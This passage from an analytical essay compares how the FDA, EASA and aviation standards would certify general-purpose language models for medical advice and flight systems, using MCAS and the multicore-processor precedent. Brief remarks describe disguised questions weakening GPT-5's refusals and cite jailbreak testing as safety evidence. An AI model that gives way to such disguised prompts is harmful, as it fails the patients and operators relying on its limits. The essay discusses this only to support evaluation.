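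The idea came from medical journals. According to Innolitics, the FDA cites a 2025 paper by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, a 2026 paper by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum*, and a 2026 paper by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* that sets out a framework for licensing clinical AI.

The main weakness of the analogy is that an examination covers only a small part of a doctor's work. It predicts the rest partly because people who have one ability usually have related ones. Someone who can explain how kidney disease affects insulin can almost certainly also tell 59 from 159, so examiners don't test for that. A language model's abilities are less predictably linked. A model that answers the kidney question may still record the wrong number, or abandon a correct answer when the patient objects. In tests by Lei and colleagues, GPT-5 became much worse at refusing off-topic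 questions once they were disguised, which would be surprising in a human receptionist.

Ranking first on a benchmark doesn't show that a model has the basic competence examiners take for granted in a person, although models that do well on one benchmark do tend to do well on others. The best model evaluated in *Pre-Flight* (2026), an aviation test of 300 multiple-choice questions, scored 82.7%, against roughly 95% for a small group of aviation professionals. *Pre-Flight* calls testing of this kind a necessary step before using generative AI in operations that aren't safety-critical, but doesn't suggest that a model scoring 95% could do a professional's job.

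Supporters of licensing can reasonably reply that the FDA's scheme would test ten kinds of competence separately instead of inferring them all from medical knowledge, and that E.3 is a test no medical board would bother to set. Models are also easier to examine than doctors in some ways. A model can answer 50,000 questions in a day, and the result applies to every identical copy, whereas a doctor's result applies to one doctor. But this testing only works for weaknesses that somebody has thought to include. Because the copies are identical, a weakness the tests leave out will reach every patient at once.

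A doctor who gives reckless advice can also be sued or lose her licence, which gives her a reason to refer a patient when she is unsure. A model faces no such penalties, so its caution has to come from training, and testers have to check it under S.3. The manufacturer can bear the liability instead. Medical groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for generative AI medical devices, on the grounds that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That would give the company a strong motive to test, but it wouldn't reproduce the doctor's hesitation over a particular patient, since the company learns of the case only afterwards.

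### Leaked questions and artificial examiners

Medical boards keep their exam questions secret, whereas the FDA, according to Wilson Sonsini, defines "benchmarking" as the use of published, reusable tests. Such tests make results easy to compare, but their questions can end up in training data. Suppose a model can answer 80% of questions like those in a test without having seen them, but it has memorised the answers to 30% of the actual ones. It will score 86%, because it gets all the memorised questions right and 80% of the others. If the pass mark is 85%, it will pass even though it would have scored only 80% on unseen questions.

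The FDA recognises this problem, known as contamination, and two related ones. A benchmark stops being useful once every model scores near the top, and its questions may not resemble real patients. The agency asks whether independent bodies could hold secret test sets. That should help, but testing a rented model sends the secret questions to the supplier's servers, so the body would need either a contract that forbids the supplier to keep them or a steady flow of new questions.

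Marking is the other bottleneck, because specialists would take months to read ten thousand conversations about insulin. Manufacturers therefore want language models to do it. The FDA seems open to this. It says an adjudicator should be independent of both the device company and the model's developer, even if the adjudicator is itself a language model. Innolitics suggests having people mark 1,000 cases, using those to prepare a model to mark the rest, and auditing it against a target of more than 95% agreement.

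A marker that is right 95% of the time can still greatly overstate how often a model gives dangerous advice. If 100 of the 10,000 conversations contain dangerous advice, the marker will catch 95 of them, but it will also flag 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Counting every flagged conversation as dangerous would put the rate at 5.9% instead of 1%. The marker is more useful for choosing which conversations specialists read, because they could find 95 of the 100 dangerous ones by reading only the 590 it flagged.

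But this assumes that the marker's mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's. If both models learned the same outdated rule about insulin, the marker will approve advice based on it every time. Choosing a marker from another developer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, so specialists would also have to read a random sample of the conversations the marker passed. By the 3/p rule, to show that a limit of 1 in 1,000 was met, they would have to read about 3,000 conversations without finding a dangerous one, which cancels much of the saving.

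### What EASA would let a language model do

European aviation is moving towards language models more cautiously. EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The concept paper isn't binding, like the FDA's, but it explicitly includes large language models, while NPA 2025-07 leaves generative AI for later.

The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which describes the opening chapters of the EASA document, says the scope is limited to artificial narrow intelligence, meaning systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. Artificial general intelligence, a system that could do almost any job, "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified." Since language models are in scope and general intelligence is not, EASA appears to classify a system by its job, much as the FDA does. A language model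 that finds pages in an aircraft manual could count as narrow, whatever else it can do. Off-the-shelf models would face strict limits on how safety-critical their jobs could be and a careful evaluation of their performance.

EASA's substitute for traceability, in which engineers show that each output occurred within the operational design domain, is harder to apply to a language model. Nobody can define that domain for questions in ordinary language, so the manual-finder would probably need restrictions on its inputs before engineers could use the method.

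Two other proposals would bring aviation closer to medicine. Systems could run in "shadow operations" to collect evidence without affecting a flight. If a system demonstrably made flying safer overall, a special EASA board could also lower its required assurance by one level. The board couldn't do this for the most catastrophic failures, and no system's required assurance could fall below a set floor.

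Dropping one level, from C to D, could make a large difference because it would remove the DO-178C objectives that trained networks have most trouble meeting. Whether EASA would allow that drop depends on the minimum level it sets. Its rules on learning assurance would still apply.

### Arguing for safety directly

Both regulators would still list the kinds of evidence they want. A more radical rule would state the goal and let the applicant argue that its system meets it. A safety case is such an argument, written with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

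A safety case for the insulin adviser might begin with the claim that it is acceptably safe for adults with type 2 diabetes whose clinician has set a treatment plan. That claim would rest on several narrower ones:

- The adviser works from the patient's true glucose reading. The evidence is that readings come straight from a connected meter.
- No recommendation can exceed the clinician's limits. Ordinary code enforces this, and engineers can trace and test that code.
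- The adviser recognises an emergency that a patient mentions in passing. The evidence is benchmarks, actors and a clinical study.
- These claims stay true after an update. The evidence is a pinned version, repeated tests and a supplier's contract.

A good safety case makes it easy to see that the third claim is the weakest. The company could strengthen that claim with more testing, or reduce how much depends on it, for example by having ordinary code call a nurse whenever the meter shows a very low reading. The rule writers would not have to anticipate that solution in a fixed list of objectives.

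The freedom is risky because people arguing that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case should have identified the danger but had become a paperwork exercise, undermined by a widespread assumption that an aircraft that had flown successfully for decades was safe anyway. A company could easily reason the same way about a popular chatbot. Assessors also have to judge each argument on its merits, which takes more expertise than checking 71 objectives. Few authorities have many people who understand both language models and safety engineering.

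In the late 2010s, a group of regulators, companies and researchers, including Holloway of NASA, developed the Overarching Properties as a compromise for aviation. They replace the long list of objectives with three properties that any approvable system should have. Intent means that the defined behaviour is what people need. Correctness means that the system does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the system the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

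The developer of a general-purpose model could supply some evidence for each. For intent, the company behind the insulin adviser could have clinicians approve its requirements for doses and emergencies, but it could not write a complete account of good conversation for them to approve. Evidence of correctness would come mainly from tests, which is a problem at the highest integrity levels but less of a problem when the alternative to the device is a fallible human.

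The approach departs most from current practice on innocuity. DO-178C treats code that traces to no requirement as a fault, and by that standard nearly everything in a language model is a fault. Innocuity would let the model keep its ability to write poems and computer programs if the applicant could show that these abilities can't hurt anyone. If the adviser can only display a dose within the clinician's limits and a few fixed messages, much of that argument is about ordinary code. If it can answer any question a patient types, the company has to argue that the model itself is harmless, with evidence from jailbreak tests, attempts to remove unneeded skills, and interpretability research.

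## Do the rules favour narrow systems, and should they?

Few of the rules mention generality. FAA regulations for aircraft equipment require a system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, whether it is a runway detector or a language model. Rail's "not recommended" grade doesn't distinguish between them either. In practice the rules still favour narrow systems, because a company can often produce the required evidence for a narrow network but rarely for a general-purpose model.

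### Closed, open or just expensive

In aviation, the rules effectively exclude general-purpose models from functions whose failure could bring down an aircraft. DO-178C requires traceability and structural coverage that trained networks can't meaningfully supply, and the draft standard for machine learning goes no higher than level C.

The rules leave more room for AI that advises people. EASA already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects for systems that support pilots and air traffic controllers, using special conditions, which are requirements written for one product where the existing rules are inadequate. In September 2026, EASA's AI Olympics competition had ten finalists from 50 entries. Ryan reports that one finalist, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Kairós says that the pilot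 still makes the decision.

Tools used on the ground face even fewer obstacles. Lufthansa Group has been investigating a troubleshooting assistant built on a language model, according to EASA. Airbus signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral AI in May 2026 and is looking first at documentation and pilot assistance, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026). Documentation is probably the easier of the two to approve, since an engineer can check a document before anyone relies on it. NASA includes generative models in its guidance on software assurance. It allows probabilistic pass marks and expects a system with low confidence in an answer to withhold it or refer the question to a person.

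| Use of a general-purpose model | Do the rules allow it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Flight controls at level A or B | Effectively no | No accepted substitute for traceability and coverage |
| Rail software at SIL 1 to 4 | In principle | Persuading an assessor without precedents |
| Advice to pilots and controllers | Yes, project by project | Limits on how much harm a wrong answer could do |
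| Avionics at level D | Yes | Cost of written requirements and tests |
| Ground tools whose output people fully check | Yes | Cost of the checking |
| Medical advice as a regulated device | In principle | Nobody knows how much evidence is enough |
| Hospital administration and general wellness | Yes, outside the device rules | None from the FDA |

In the middle of the table, cost affects the choice between general-purpose and narrow systems more than prohibition does. The FAA wants to avoid "undue burdens" at low levels of risk, because they would stop companies from gaining the experience that higher levels will need. Even so, evidence for a general-purpose model is expensive. Suppose an airline uses one model for ten approved jobs. Each job needs its own requirements and tests, and when the supplier changes the model, the airline has to repeat the tests for all ten. If the airline used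 ten narrow networks instead, it would usually have to retest only the one that changed. The shared model may be cheaper to develop, but the cost of retesting after a few updates could cancel out the saving.

In medicine, uncertainty also discourages companies from seeking authorisation. The FDA's parent department says no generative AI device has been authorised so far. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies are staying with products that don't trigger device rules because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig." The FDA has encouraged some developers, however. It granted breakthrough designation, which speeds up review, to tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft radiology reports. A pilot programme called TEMPO also lets participants collect data from real use without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive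 behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### Reasons to prefer the narrow system

Unneeded abilities matter more when the consequences of failure are worse. If the model that finds pages in the aircraft manual can also write poems, the worst likely result is an odd message on a screen. A flight-control system with unspecified abilities might use one at the wrong moment, and the crew may have only seconds to notice. DO-178C treats unexplained code as a fault, and the reason for doing so is stronger for flight control than for searching the manual.

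A small system is also cheaper to examine. Researchers could check collision-avoidance networks at every point in a table because the job had only a few numerical inputs. For a general-purpose model, the same money would pay for testing only a sample of its behaviour in one job. If a narrow product and a general one do that job equally well, the narrow one gives a company more assurance for its money.

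Responsibility is also clearer for narrow systems. The FAA relies on the designer to answer for a system's behaviour, and warns that talking about AI as if it were a person can obscure this. It says AI can perform autopilot functions but can't be a copilot, because it isn't accountable. A company that has to answer for its system can do so more easily if it trained a runway network on its own images than if it rents a language model that someone else trained on data it may never have seen.

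Pilots have a related worry about their own liability, which the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) raise in their joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. Suppose a system recommends landing at the nearest airport, but the captain thinks a longer runway further away is safer. If she overrules the system and the landing goes badly, a court may ask why she ignored it. She may therefore follow advice she thinks is wrong. The associations want AI to offer a choice of options with a stated level of confidence, never a single outcome, and to leave the pilot in control of any action.

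They also consider untraceable "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. Investigators need to know why an aircraft did what it did, so the argument doesn't depend on pilots' interest in protecting their jobs.

But this objection rules out most trained networks, including the runway detector. Someone who accepts the detector because of its test results needs another reason to reject the general-purpose model. The effort needed to produce evidence and the model's unspecified abilities are better reasons.

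### MCAS and the requirements behind it

Narrow software can kill people too. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and its nose tended to pitch up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a very narrow function in the flight control computer. When the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

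*Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* (Hampton and Daniels, 2021) explains that Boeing's safety assessment rated a failure of MCAS as "Major", which set the target at one failure in 100,000 flight hours and the software level at C. Boeing based this rating on the assumptions that MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at high speed and that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction. In a simulator in 2012, however, one test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic.

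Boeing later found that 0.6 degrees wasn't enough at low speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. It considered the hazards less serious at low speed and didn't test them further in the simulator. MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two sensors and could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Level C didn't require a detailed analysis of individual component failures, and nobody tested what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly.

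On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the left sensor was wrong by 21 degrees. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew lost control, and 189 people died. Another faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March, and 157 people died.

Nothing indicates that the MCAS software failed to meet its requirements. It received a high angle-of-attack reading and lowered the nose, as specified. The FAA (2020) identified three safety issues in MCAS itself: its reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser. All three were design decisions, and Boeing's repairs changed what the software was meant to do. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

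The MCAS software did what its detailed requirements said, but those requirements failed to deliver what the higher-level ones and the law demanded. In certification terms, the software passed verification but its requirements failed validation. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* concluded that MCAS didn't meet its own design requirements. At the level of the whole aircraft, Boeing had required that MCAS not interfere objectionably with the pilots' flying, and it plainly did. *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, a document on a US Senate committee's website, also lists the three issues as breaches of the airworthiness regulations.

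The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, reviewed the certification afterwards. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), warned that regulations can't anticipate every scenario in a complex aircraft, so "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety". The panel also found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function, according to American Machinist's *FAA Under Fire for 737 MAX Certification Process*.

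The MCAS case weakens the claim that a narrow specification makes a system safe, but it gives much less support to the case for general-purpose models. Comparing two sensors would have exposed the absurd reading, and engineers can program and verify that comparison in the ordinary way. A model with broad knowledge might also have noticed the error, but somebody would still have had to decide which sensors it read and how far it could move the stabiliser, and those were the decisions that went wrong. MCAS also reveals a weakness in the level C cap, which would have permitted a trained network to do the same job under the same mistaken assessment.

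### How good is the evidence for the process?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review credits certification with a major role in aviation's safety record, which in 2019 stood at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. It's hard to say how much the software standards contributed to this record. Over the same decades, the industry also improved its engines, training, weather forecasts and accident investigations. Almost every airliner's software follows DO-178 or something close to it, so there is no comparison group. The most critical software also usually sits in systems with the most backups, and those backups can hide its failures.

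There is little direct evidence. Britain's defence ministry had analysts re-examine the software of the C-130J military transport after certification. They found errors, a small share of them relevant to safety, and reported no clear difference between level A and level B code. Level A differs from level B mainly in requiring MC/DC and more independent checking, so this result casts more doubt on that extra work than on the method as a whole.

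Supporters of general-purpose models can fairly object that regulators require a process whose benefits nobody has measured. But this also means that nobody knows which parts can be dropped safely. The safety record supports the process as a whole, and approving a language model for a critical function would mean dropping several parts at once. For airliners, that uncertainty seems a better argument for caution than for relaxing the rules.

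### When keeping a model out costs lives

Excluding a system as a precaution does harm if that system would have done better than whatever people use now. EASA accepts that some AI applications allow safety improvements that conventional methods couldn't achieve. The harm is easy to overlook because investigators study crashes caused by faulty systems, but not those that an excluded system would have prevented.

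The benefit lost by excluding a new AI system depends on how safe the field already is. At the 2019 crash rate, a system that halved fatal airliner crashes would prevent one crash in every 5 to 6 million flights. A system that caused one extra crash per million flights would roughly quadruple the rate. A new system could therefore worsen airliner safety far more than it could improve it. Medicine has much more room for improvement. Doctors miss diagnoses every day, so a device can be far from perfect and still help. Waymo's comparison with human drivers works for the same reason.

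The most relevant clinical comparison is a 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. For some of the clinicians, a language model read the notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the warnings made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without. These figures include any mistakes that the warnings caused. However, patients in the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they later said they felt better, and OpenAI supplied the model.

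Other results look more dramatic but come from artificial settings. Google researchers, writing in *Nature* in 2025, had actors describe symptoms by text chat to AMIE, a language model tuned for medical conversation, or to one of 20 primary care doctors. Over 159 scenarios, AMIE diagnosed more accurately, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. But the doctors weren't used to consulting by text. The same year, Microsoft researchers tested a system built on OpenAI's o3 model with 304 difficult published cases. It correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of them, while experienced doctors averaged 20% on the cases they tried. But the doctors had to work without the search engines, textbooks and colleagues they could normally consult.

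A randomised study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, shows how much of this advantage can disappear when patients use a model themselves. They gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever methods they normally would. Some users left out important symptoms, and others didn't act on correct suggestions. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old, but better models still depend on what the patient types.

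The evidence is strongest for models that advise clinicians, a use that American device rules already partly exempt. It is weaker for models that advise patients directly, a use for which those rules are hardest to avoid. A regulator could reasonably ease the path for a tool like Penda's, whose errors a clinician can catch, and still require a prospective study of the insulin adviser.

### Patients who don't wait for certification

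The rules can't keep people from using general-purpose models for medical questions. Commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory meeting in 2025 that nearly a quarter of language-model users in one study had used a model for mental health, according to MedTech Dive. He also said that some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

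How the rules apply depends a lot on how a company describes its product. In 2024, Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors. The feature analyses a user's data and gives personal wellness recommendations, and Dexcom said it needed no premarket submission. OpenAI unveiled ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. According to McCarty (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, professional use of the product could bring the company under FDA regulation, which generative AI had largely avoided until then.

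Strict rules may therefore push patients towards less thoroughly tested products. The company that makes the insulin adviser would have to test whether the adviser recognises an emergency that a patient mentions in passing. A chatbot that makes no medical claims needs no such test, although a patient can ask it the same question about tonight's dose. If the cost of approval keeps the adviser off the market, some patients will ask the chatbot instead.

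This is a good reason to worry about the gap between the two sets of rules, but it doesn't show which set should change. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous health uses of generative AI. Luis Gil Abinader of the non-profit Generation Patient wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not their makers market them for health. Cheaper approval for the adviser would help only if patients switched to it, and many might not. People like chatbots partly because they will answer anything, whereas a certified adviser would have to decline many questions.

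The displacement argument is much weaker in aviation. A pilot might look something up with a chatbot on her phone, but nobody can connect one to the flight controls when the approved version is late.

### The multicore precedent

Aviation regulators have previously approved a technology that was hard to certify, the multicore processor. Its cores can run different programs at the same time, but they share memory and the connections to it, so one program can slow another down. Suppose the thrust reverser's calculation has to finish within 5 milliseconds. It takes 2 milliseconds when nothing else is running, but 7 when a map display on another core is using the memory heavily. The calculation then misses its deadline, even though every line of code is correct and it passes every test run with the other cores idle.

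For years, many avionics companies dealt with this by switching off all the cores but one. An international group of certification authorities published a position paper on multicore processors in 2014 and revised it in 2016. EASA turned this work into formal guidance, AMC 20-193, in 2022, and the FAA followed with AC 20-193 in 2024. The guidance, often written jointly as A(M)C 20-193, adds objectives to those in DO-178C. Developers must identify the interference channels, the routes by which software on one core can affect software on another. They must prevent or limit the interference, and show that each program works correctly and finishes on time when all the programs run together.

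This precedent is encouraging in some ways. Makers of commercial chips, much like suppliers of language models, design their products mainly for other markets and may not tell an avionics company everything about how they work. The authorities kept the required level of safety. They worked out what the old arrangement had guaranteed, which was that a program had the processor to itself, and asked for other evidence of the same thing. A company that wants to replace traceability for a general-purpose model has to do something similar.

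But the reverser's requirement is the same on any chip, its code still traces to that requirement, and the new objectives for multicore processors mostly concern timing and shared resources. Engineers can work out from a chip's design which parts the cores share, then load those parts heavily and measure the delay. Nobody can draw up a similar list of the ways one ability of a language model might affect another. Even the multicore problem, which is bounded, took ten years to get from the first position paper to guidance in both Europe and North America.

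Avionics companies were also under commercial pressure to adopt multicore processors, because chip makers were moving away from single-core ones, which would eventually have become hard to buy. No similar shortage is forcing them to use a language model to control a thrust reverser, where ordinary Ada code works well. Pressure to use language models is more likely to come from tasks that engineers have never managed to program conventionally, such as understanding a doctor's notes or a garbled radio call.
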